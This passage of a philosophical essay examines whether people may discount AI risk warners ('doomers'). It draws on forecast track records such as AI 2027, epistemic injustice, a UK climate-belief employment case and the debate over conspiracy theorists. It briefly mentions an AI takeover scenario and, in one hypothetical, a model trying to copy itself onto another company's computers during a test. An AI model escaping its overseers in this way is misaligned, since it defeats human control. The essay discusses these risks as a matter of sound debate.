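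This survey doesn't give a base rate for warners either. Most of the participants came from one newsletter and its social media following, and they may never have warned anybody in public. Epoch AI doesn't compare them with people who weren't worried. The survey is still evidence against the idea that worried people can't make accurate predictions about AI.

The best-known public warning with dates in it is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the scenario's creators, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. They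 had expected AI to score 85 percent on the software test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which they thought gave the topic too much weight, so they averaged by category. Counting all 15 equally would have raised the headline mean to 75 percent and made them look better.

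It's also unclear how much of the scenario was a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that a specific scenario can be worth working out even if it is unlikely. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. If events take longer, he won't necessarily have judged badly, since a forecaster's median leaves about a 50% chance of a later date.

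The grading gives people a reason to push back the authors' predicted dates. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted speed, something they expected in three years would take about four and a half. The grading can't show whether they are right that such AI would be dangerous, because nobody has built it yet.

People who worry about AI disagree with each other about when powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic predicts that it will exist by early 2027, but Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives that prediction about a 6 percent chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, that will count against Anthropic's judgment and in favor of Redwood's, but a single error rate for "doomers" would group the two together.

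### The charge of crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, the boy knows there is no wolf, and the villagers stop believing him because he himself has lied to them. Roose's version of the charge is about a whole group of people whose warnings are sincere. It holds only if they predicted that particular AI systems would cause a catastrophe, and that catastrophe never happened.

People who make the charge rarely quote such a prediction. Some mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news, not about human extinction. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories carried on, but the letter hadn't predicted that the world would end if they did.

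A milder criticism is fairer. Some campaigners have proposed strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in public use. If those models keep turning out to be harmless, people have some reason to think these campaigners overestimate danger, even if the campaigners said only that harm was possible.

Someone with good judgment can raise many false alarms, because a small precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger, as with the dam inspection. Suppose the villagers benefit from going out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. If the boy shouts each time the chance reaches 2 percent, about 98 of every 100 shouts will be false alarms, and he will be doing what they need. The villagers can complain if he says he is certain, or if wolves turn up much less often than he says.

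Accusing someone of crying wolf requires a record of that person's own predictions, and some AI risk warners have one. Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year," and *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, rates this as mostly false. A listener can reasonably distrust the next date he gives. She has no reason to discount Hinton's forecasts in the same way, since he gave a range of 15 years and called his estimate of doom a wild guess.

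A listener can start with a very low credence that AI will kill everyone, because humans have never gone extinct and most feared disasters don't happen. That is a judgment about the claim rather than the speaker. If she lowers her credence again because the speaker belongs to a class whose warnings have all failed, she is probably counting the rarity of extinction twice. If she doesn't lower it again, she isn't neglecting a known base rate, because no one has established how much less reliable these speakers are than anyone else.

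## Whether discounting AI risk warners treats them unequally

Suppose somebody made the missing count and found that only 2 percent of AI risk warners' past predictions had come true. A listener who relied on that figure would be judging speakers by their group. But she would face Gendler's dilemma only if this conflicted with a commitment to equality, and many group judgments don't. Life insurers charge smokers more, for example, and hardly anyone thinks this insults smokers.

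### Why judging by group can be unfair

Race differs from smoking partly because racial prejudice affects people almost everywhere they go. Franklin faced an assumption at the Cosmos Club that he could also have faced in a bank, a hotel or a court. AI risk warners have no comparable problem. Being called a "doomer" may keep someone from getting a hearing at the White House, but landlords and police officers don't know or care what he thinks about AI. Even in politics the effect is uneven, since Trump called the warnings a hoax in the same month that members of Congress came to Soares for advice. Fricker would call a prejudice like this incidental. AI risk warners would have a much stronger claim of unequal treatment if a government started refusing visas or research grants to people who had signed letters about AI risk.

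A group statistic can also result from an injustice. The strangers whom Nora asked about tax law knew less, on average, because a government had given their group bad schools, and using the statistic harmed them a second time. If warners turned out to have a poor record, the likely reasons would be that AI is hard to forecast or that they reason badly, and neither is a wrong done to them. A partial exception is that AI companies keep much of what they know secret, so people outside them have to predict with worse information. But companies keep the same secrets from skeptics and journalists, so this is hardly an injustice against warners in particular.

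Another complaint is that judging people by group ignores what they have done with their own lives. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy. The woman at the Cosmos Club gave no weight to any of Franklin's choices, including the suit he wore.

This complaint partly fits AI risk warners. People usually work out their opinions about AI for themselves, so a hearer who takes a warner's opinion into account is responding to her choices. But a hearer who decides that she must belong to a cult, or that someone else scripted her warning, treats her opinion as something that merely happened to her. Goertzel at least looked into Coxon's own history. The suggestion that the uproar over his post was a "psyop" leaves little room for the possibility that Coxon and the people who agreed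 with him had made up their own minds.

### Tom Robinson as a communist

The philosopher Spencer Case thinks people can suffer epistemic injustice for their politics even if nobody has ever oppressed their group. Case (2020) asks us to imagine that Tom Robinson, the defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, is a white member of the American Communist Party. Most people in his county consider communism godless and evil. The evidence supports his denial as it does in the novel, but the jurors are sure the communist did it and convict him. Case thinks whatever goes wrong in the novel goes wrong here too.

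The example doesn't quite fit Case's purpose, because the police in 1930s Alabama did arrest and beat communists. A second variation avoids this problem. Robinson is black again, but in this history Africans came to the United States as ordinary immigrants and faced bigotry only occasionally. Case seems right that it is strange to say this Robinson has less of a grievance than the original one.

However, any defendant is entitled to a verdict based on the evidence, whatever group he belongs to. The jurors also used Robinson's politics to answer an unrelated question. A hearer would do something similar if she refused to believe an AI risk warner's account of a car accident because he was a doomer. It is less clear that she wrongs him by considering his opinions about AI when he is talking about AI.

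Case cites evidence that political dislike spreads to unrelated questions. In a 2019 experiment by Marks and colleagues, participants who could earn money by sorting shapes correctly undervalued the sorting skill of people who disagreed with them about politics. In 2015 Iyengar and Westwood asked people to choose which of two high school seniors should receive a scholarship. About 80 percent of partisans chose the student from their own party, often over one with better grades. Neither study covered AI, and opinions about AI may not yet divide people as sharply as parties do.

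Case also thinks a hearer may sometimes hold someone's convictions against him, because some views are so irrational that holding one is a reason to distrust a person on every controversial subject. His examples include the belief that the moon landing was faked. Fear of an AI catastrophe isn't such a view, since Hinton and Bengio share it and many of their colleagues take it seriously. Case adds that a speaker who is wrong can still suffer an injustice if hearers discount him far more than his mistake warrants. Treating his opinion as a sickness is one way of doing that, and calling people a "doomer cult" comes close to it.

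### An employee who feared for the climate

British law gives some support to the idea that believing in a coming catastrophe can entitle a person to equal treatment. Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at Grainger, a property company, until July 2008. The company said it had made him redundant, but he said it had discriminated against him because of his beliefs about climate change. He relied on regulations that protected employees' religious and philosophical beliefs. Nicholson had stopped flying, renovated his house to save energy and cut down on meat, and he said he feared "very much for the future of the human race."

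The judgment, which appears in full in Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change Can Be A Legally Protected Philosophical* (2021), dealt only with whether such a belief could count. Nicholson's lawyer, Dinah Rose, described it as the belief that mankind is heading toward catastrophic climate change and that everyone therefore has a moral duty to help prevent it and to persuade others to do the same. In November 2009 Mr Justice Burton ruled that this could be a philosophical belief if it met five conditions:

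1. The person genuinely holds it.
2. It is a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of the available information.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior.
4. It is reasonably cogent, serious, coherent and important.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

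Grainger's lawyer argued that the regulations shouldn't cover beliefs that rest on science or politics. Burton disagreed, and gave Darwinism as an example of a scientific belief that must be able to qualify. Rose suggested that a belief that mankind is heading for *economic* catastrophe, along with a similar duty, could qualify too. There seems to be no reason to treat the same belief about AI differently. A belief doesn't have to be popular, either. In 2021 the same tribunal held, in *Forstater v CGD Europe*, that the last condition rules out only extreme views such as Nazism.

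Burton took the second condition from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who did not want to hear cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples. McClintock found the evidence for these adoptions unconvincing but accepted that further research might change his mind, so the tribunal decided that his objection wasn't a philosophical belief. Hinton seems to be in the same position. His estimate of the chance of doom is a viewpoint based on the present state of information, as a credence should be. Oddly, someone who was certain of doom and had organized his life around it would have a better legal claim than Hinton, even though Hinton's willingness to change his mind is a reason to listen to him. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) noted that the ruling left open questions about how beliefs relate to scientific evidence.

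Grainger and Nicholson settled before a tribunal could decide whether the company had discriminated against Nicholson. Even if he had won, nobody would have had to agree with him about the climate. Burton mentions the clash between people who want schools to teach only creationism and those who want them to teach only Darwinism. An employer could treat both groups equally at work but couldn't believe both. The case shows that people can have a claim to equal treatment at work because of a conviction, but that claim doesn't extend to being believed.

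### What a conviction tells a hearer

One reply to Case is that people choose their convictions but not their race. Case answers that political beliefs are no more chosen than religious ones, and most people think religious discrimination is wrong. He is right that choice isn't quite the issue, since Soares, for example, couldn't stop believing in AI risk even if someone offered him money.

A better distinction is that people can be asked to give reasons for their convictions. A hearer can ask Soares why he expects a catastrophe and judge his answer, but it would make no sense to ask Franklin to justify being black. If she rejects the warning because Soares's reasons are poor, she has treated him as responsible for his opinions, though a hearer who never asked for his reasons can't use this defense.

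Convictions also affect how much a speaker's behavior reveals. Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that something alarming is happening inside an AI company, and then a researcher there resigns with a public warning. A researcher with no earlier fears about AI might have a 20 percent chance of doing this if something alarming were happening and a 1 percent chance if it weren't. For a researcher who had feared AI for years, the figures might be 40 and 20 percent, because he might resign anyway.

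| Researcher | Chance of resigning if something is alarming | Chance of resigning if nothing is | Hearer's credence after he resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier fears | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| Feared AI for years | 40% | 20% | 18% |

The hearer learns much less from the second researcher's resignation because he would have been likely to leave in either case. She does him no injustice by saying so, since she isn't using an error rate for doomers or assuming that he is dishonest. If he also described what he had seen, his description could be far stronger evidence than his resignation.

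Another objection is that many warners are powerful, and it would be strange to say that Amodei or Musk can't get a hearing. Powerful people can still suffer injustice, as Franklin's evening at the Cosmos Club shows. *A Flock of Dodos and the Battle Against the Zombies* (Smith 2025) describes a kind of epistemic injustice that is specific to scientific experts. But Franklin's eminence failed to protect him because the prejudice was about his race, whereas the prejudice against doomers is about an opinion, and several people who hold it have more influence over AI than almost anyone who mocks them for it.

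### The dispute over conspiracy theorists

Philosophers have argued at length about whether hearers may dismiss one class of people, conspiracy theorists, for what they believe. *Generalists* think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, while *particularists* think people have to judge each theory on its own evidence. The dispute was still going in July 2026, when the program of a philosophy conference, AAP (2026), included a panel on it with Charles Pigden, M R. X. Dentith and Steve Clarke.

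In 2016 Quassim Cassam, a prominent generalist, invented a man called Oliver, who believes that elements of the US government carried out the September 11 attacks. Cassam explained this belief by Oliver's character, calling him "gullible, cynical and prejudiced." Dentith (2023) recounts in *Some Conspiracy Theories* that by 2019 Cassam had come to think that the character of conspiracy theorists was a side issue and that their theories were mainly a form of right-wing propaganda. Boudry (2022) defends a more moderate generalism in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, which holds that conspiracy theories deserve suspicion at first sight.

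Pigden and Dentith define a conspiracy theory as a theory that says there was a conspiracy. The accepted account of September 11 is then a conspiracy theory too, because nineteen hijackers and al-Qaeda planned the attacks in secret. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* acknowledges that, on this definition, it is hard to see why anyone should dismiss theories just for being conspiracy theories. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup argue that the disagreement over whether to dismiss them is, as it stands, only about words, since each side is right given what it means by the term. They think a real disagreement can still be recovered from it.

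The word "doomer" causes the same confusion. In Coxon's sense, a doomer thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing. Others use the word to mean someone who exaggerates the danger. Doomers in that second sense are wrong by definition, but a hearer must show that Coxon exaggerates before she can call him one. If she calls him a doomer because he fits his own definition, then dismisses him because doomers exaggerate, she has switched meanings.

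Coady (2021) argues in *Conspiracy theory as heresy* that the label "conspiracy theorist" stigmatizes people who disagree with official opinion, as "heretic" did in medieval Europe. He says that people given the label suffer testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because hearers give them less credence than they should. This can't be true in every case, since people who say the moon landing was faked get as much credence as they deserve. But Coady is right that a label can make hearers stop listening before they know the evidence, and "doomer" can do this as easily as "conspiracy theorist".

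Dentith says that even if the generalists' criticisms apply to many conspiracy theories, they are best used as guidelines for examining particular ones. This compromise also works for AI. For example, M. Giulia Napolitano thinks people who believe conspiracy theories hold them in a way that lets them explain away any contrary evidence. A hearer could check whether a particular warner does this by asking what would change his mind. Lifland and Kokotajlo published predictions with dates and then a list of the ones they had got wrong, which is some evidence that they don't hold their beliefs this way.

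The best reason for suspecting conspiracy theories as a class doesn't apply to AI warnings. Conspiracy theories, in the everyday sense, usually contradict the people best placed to know, and most theories of that kind have been false. AI warnings don't contradict an expert consensus, because the experts disagree with each other. The warners also aren't mostly amateurs. *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories* quotes Cassam on "amateur sleuths and Internet detectives," a phrase that hardly describes Hinton or OpenAI's chief scientist.

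*Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) also criticizes generalists for concentrating on outsiders and neglecting conspiracy theories from dominant institutions. Trump's claim in September 2026 that AI warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy" is a good example of the latter. Anyone who dismisses conspiracy theories as a class should be at least as suspicious of his claim as of the warnings, and a particularist would ask for his evidence.

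### One warning from three speakers

Three researchers might each report that a new AI model tried to copy itself onto another company's computers during a test, and that they expect later models to succeed. A listener might discount one report because the researcher is a Black woman, another because the researcher is a doomer, and the third because the researcher works for an AI company.

| Reason for the discount | Prejudice in many areas of life? | Relevant to reliability about AI? | Would the hearer be ashamed of it? |
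|---|---|---|---|
| She is a Black woman | Yes | No | Usually |
| She is a doomer | No | Sometimes | Seldom |
| She works for an AI company | No | Yes, but it can count in her favor | No |

The company employee has the weakest complaint. Her job gives her both inside knowledge and a financial interest, and a sensible listener considers both. If the news would lose her employer money, her report is more believable because it goes against that interest. The doomer can complain if the listener ignores her test results, which other people could check, but not if the listener considers her reasons and then gives less weight to her prediction about later models. The Black woman can complain about any discount due to her race or sex, however small.

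Clear cases of the first kind are hard to document, because hearers rarely admit to them. The best-known possible case is that of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two Black computer scientists. In 2018 they reported that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs were wrong up to 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men. The next year Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found a similar gap in Amazon's program. Amazon called the findings misleading and said the researchers had tested the wrong feature of an outdated version. Dozens of AI researchers, including Bengio, signed a letter defending the work.

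In December 2020 Gebru left Google after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Shortly before she left, she had sent colleagues an email criticizing how the company treated women and minorities.

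The events alone don't show that race and sex affected how these companies responded, though many of the critics' supporters believe they did and may be right. Amazon and Google had commercial reasons to resist such criticism from anybody. Two months after Gebru left, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the white researcher who had led the team with her. In response to the 2018 findings, Microsoft reduced its program's error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8 to 1.5 percent within about a year. To isolate the effect of race or sex, someone would have to present the same findings under different names and compare the reactions.

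Buolamwini and Gebru were also describing harms that were already happening, not warning about extinction, and Gebru has sharply criticized people who focus on AI wiping out humanity. In 2023, when an interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru and other critics who had left Google, he said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. He was comparing the size of the dangers, though, and didn't call Gebru an unreliable witness.

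The last column of the table matters for Gendler's argument because her conflict arises only for categories that are "prevalent yet disavowed." A hearer who believes in equality and catches herself doubting the Black researcher has this conflict, unlike one who is happy to divide people into doomers and everyone else.

Some hearers do disavow the label "doomer" but are still influenced by it, like Gendler's thinkers, who have associations they reject. For example, an editor might believe in judging arguments on their merits, but notice that she skims anything a doomer sends her. She can ignore the label without giving up an accurate base rate, because nobody has one. She can try to correct this bad habit by reading more carefully without becoming less accurate, so she doesn't face Gendler's dilemma.

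### The people a warning is about

Suppose someone reports a smell of gas in an apartment building, and the gas company's operator ignores the call because of the caller's accent. The operator wrongs the caller, but the people asleep in the building have a more serious complaint, which does not depend on whether the operator treated the caller as an equal.

Either complaint can exist without the other. If the warning had come in an unsigned note, ignoring it would have insulted nobody, but the residents would have been in just as much danger. Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, argues for the opposite case, in which a hearer's two prejudices about a speaker cancel out, so that the speaker receives the right amount of credibility but still suffers an injustice. For example, an operator might distrust the caller because she is a woman but also trust her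 too much because she sounds upper-class. If the operator then sends an engineer, the residents have lost nothing, but the caller may still have been wronged.

Whether the discount endangers other people depends on what the hearer decides to do. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the disaster is more than 1 percent likely. If the evidence supports a credence of 2 percent, but an official lowers hers to 0.5 percent because the speaker is a doomer, she will skip the precaution. She saves 1 unit and exposes other people to an expected loss of 2. If the evidence had supported only 0.4 percent, the same discount would have made no difference to other people, because she would rightly have skipped the precaution anyway.

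This reason for care doesn't require sympathy for the warner, so it applies to a rude billionaire as much as to a junior researcher. If the warner is right, those who would die include people who have never heard of him, and may include the hearer. This reason resembles César's reason for checking his car in Fritz's example.

Concern about treating warners unequally isn't a reason to believe them more than the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 0.5 percent and an official raises her credence to 2 percent because she is afraid of insulting the speaker, she spends 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.5 units. Someone is worse off as a result, perhaps patients who wait longer for a drug that AI could have helped to find. The people affected need her to be accurate, and to look for more evidence when it is easy to get.

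Labels can also stop warnings from reaching anyone. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls it *testimonial smothering* when people hold back what they know because they expect an ignorant reaction. She wrote mainly about Black women, but the same pressure could lead an engineer to leave a worrying test result out of his report so that colleagues won't call him a doomer. Coady makes a similar point about the label "conspiracy theory", which he says helps real conspirators avoid discovery.

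### People who play the danger down

People who doubt that AI is dangerous get labels too. Yampolskiy titled one of his papers "AI Risk Denialism," which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites. The word "denialism" associates skeptics with people who reject climate science or deny the Holocaust. It is at least as insulting as "doomer," and less accurate, because AI experts have no consensus that skeptics could be denying.

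Their claim to equal treatment is about as strong as the warners'. They don't suffer prejudice in most areas of life, and no injustice explains their record, whatever it is, but they can reasonably object if listeners treat their opinions as mere products of their jobs. British law would treat the two groups similarly. The regulations in Nicholson's case also covered a lack of belief, so he could not lawfully have discriminated against a colleague for not sharing his views on the climate. Burton added that someone might be able to establish the opposite conviction as a philosophical belief too.

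A hearer can also take a skeptic's interests into account. Nick Clegg dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative and "somewhat futuristic" while he was Meta's president of global affairs, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Meta was building AI, so Clegg's view suited his employer, whereas an employee's warning about his own company's product usually doesn't. A hearer who gives Clegg's opinion less weight for that reason is applying the same rule to both, even though the results differ. She should apply the rule about earlier convictions in the same way. LeCun has doubted the danger for years, so she learns little when he calls another new model harmless, and she would learn much more if Yampolskiy called it harmless.

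Ignoring skeptics can also put other people at risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments on both sides of the debate. Five speakers argue that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and wars fought with AI are more credible threats than an AI takeover. Others say the focus on extinction draws attention away from more concrete harms. If they are right, a government that dismisses them as industry shills may spend its money and attention on the wrong danger. A hearer can assess their argument about the relative size of these threats without knowing who pays the speakers.
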